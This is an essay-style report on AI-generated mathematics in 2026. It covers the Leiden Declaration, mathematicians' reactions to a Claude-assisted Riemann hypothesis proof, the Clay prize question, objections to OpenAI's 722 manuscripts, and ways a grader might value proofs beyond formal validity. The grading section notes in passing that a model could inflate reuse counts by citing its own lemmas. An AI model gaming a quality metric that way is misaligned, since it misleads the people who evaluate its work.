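The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for results obtained with AI. It has more than 2,600 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It suggests that mathematical organizations require people to describe the central arguments, and insist on formal verification "when appropriate". It also calls for results to appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting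 role. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was formally verified within a day, but as of early December 2026 no journal had published a complete account of it for human readers.

### Reactions to the Riemann hypothesis proof

Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew it was correct, "but we just don't know what the proof is". James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was already "98 or 99 percent certain" of it before the certification, according to a press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, as International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. He wants an explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

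Kontorovich, also quoted in Head Topics, said a mathematician should come away from reading a paper with a deep understanding of the result. He trusts the computer because it is "way pickier than I am", and expects the proof to satisfy him too once he has worked through it. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called the announcement historic but expected a "long and difficult" journey to real understanding.

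In March 2026, eight months before the proof, Terence Tao explained why mathematicians prize such problems. According to Understanding AI, he was fairly sure a solution would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October he still thought one might take until 2050. By his standard, much of the proof's value depends on what Claude had to invent. There are early signs of a new connection. In a note quoted by thezvi, Alpöge describes how the proof carries an argument about a simpler counterpart of the problem over to the whole numbers. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier, weaker result. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was conceptually new.

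Other mathematicians objected to how Alpöge released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found the four-page note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better first, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. Granville's complaint is more convincing, because a clearer note would have helped everybody. The immediate release let others check the code the next day, and Anthropic's own team published a much shorter version within a week. Neither step required Alpöge to understand all the mathematics first.

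According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng went further in The Observer. She compared the proof to a helicopter flight to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering. The comparison fits if a proof's value lies in people working it out. But many mathematicians mainly needed to know that the hypothesis was true, because they had proved theorems that assume it. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. That guarantee no longer depends on an unproved assumption, even though nobody yet understands the whole proof.

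### The undecided Clay prize

The Riemann hypothesis carries the same $1 million prize as the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require publication in a qualifying journal, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians. Only people can receive the money, and the rules do not mention AI. Bridson told the BBC that the institute wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era" and had not decided whether Alpöge could win.

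The institute has time to decide, because the two years cannot end before December 2028 if they begin with publication. International Business Times Australia reports that any award must also wait until "formal verification" is complete, which presumably means the institute's own procedure, since the Lean check was over in November.

An earlier Millennium Prize shows that the winner need not write the definitive account. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote detailed expositions, and in 2010 the institute awarded him the prize, which he declined. Rubinstein or another mathematician could write a similar exposition for the Riemann hypothesis. But Perelman understood his own argument and lectured on it, whereas Alpöge has written that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Alpöge's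 case also raises the question of how much of the solution a person has to contribute.

### The objections to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The argument over understanding had become heated in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, including many well-known open problems. Two days later the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a new organization that promotes mathematics as a human-led discipline, condemned the release. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* quotes its main objections:

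- Mathematicians had not asked for the work, and the AHM rejects OpenAI's claim that the release advances the subject.
- Publishing hundreds of files at once demonstrates power, not scholarship.
- OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians but ignored its main request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models. The group fears a two-tier system in which the laboratories outrun everyone else.

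The AHM urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and soon had more than 1,000 members. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026) explains that members promise not to work with AI companies and not to have chatbots write their papers, lecture notes or books. Giving up AI in research altogether is optional, though several headlines, including that article's own, claimed that all the members had sworn it off.

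Tao shared the AHM's statement. He accepts that mathematicians can treat many of the formalized results as correct, but finds the papers often obscure and hastily written, which makes their meaning hard to extract. Twenty-five leading mathematicians had made a related argument before the release, in an open letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

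OpenAI promised to correct errors openly and to fund workshops on understanding the results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the three withdrawn manuscripts had none.

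Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, responded to dismissive critics in general. One of the manuscripts claims to prove a conjecture that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for as long as he had known her, but he predicted that some people would still deny that any of the results were real mathematics. His response counters that denial, but most of the AHM's objections would still apply even if every proof were correct.

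The AHM's weakest complaint is that nobody asked for the work, since mathematicians publish open problems so that others will solve them. The loss of understanding is more serious. If a specialist needs 40 hours to understand one manuscript, all 722 would take about 14 years of full-time work, while the model used about three hours of heavy computing per result. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests what could happen if people decide that a field is finished before they have learned from the new proofs. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wept when he found that the release covered 16 problems he had worked on for years. Workshops could help people understand the proofs, but they would not give outsiders access to the model.

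### What a grader could measure besides validity

The kernel's result cannot distinguish a good valid proof from a poor one. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so in its logic a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a compact one would be interchangeable. A grader who wants to reward anything beyond validity has to examine something other than the kernel's result.

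Reuse is the easiest quality to measure, because software can count how many later projects cite a lemma. However, convenient results tend to get higher counts than deep ones. For example, Isabelle's tool for finding positions in lists is reused often. Counts also take time to accumulate, and a model could raise them by citing its own lemmas.

Lean can't test whether one theorem is more general than another just by checking that the first implies the second. A more general theorem should imply the special case, but once Lean has proofs of both, each trivially implies the other, so the grader would need restrictions like SemantEq's. Even then, "T, and 17 plus 18 equals 35" implies T without being usefully more general.

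New ideas are harder to measure. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians set up First Proof, a test of AI systems on research questions whose answers the group had not yet published. One critic told Scientific American that the correct AI solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", but that was an expert's impression, given months before the autumn's results. Keating was more specific about OpenAI's weaker result on the Riemann hypothesis, which he found combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. By Tao's standard, such a combination could still be new if nobody had connected those areas before. A program can list the lemmas that a proof cites, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether combining them was surprising.

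People have also asked models to judge importance. After OpenAI's October release, one commentator had GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 rank the mathematical discoveries of the past three years. He reported that 81% of the top results came from that release, but the share was 59% in Fable's top 100. A laboratory's score could therefore depend heavily on which model is the judge.

A grader could assess an explanation by asking a mathematician who has read it to name the idea that makes the proof work, as Scholze could after the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Thurston's career suggests another test, whether other people use the ideas to prove new theorems. That can take years, so the test is useless as a training reward, but a prize committee can wait for the result.
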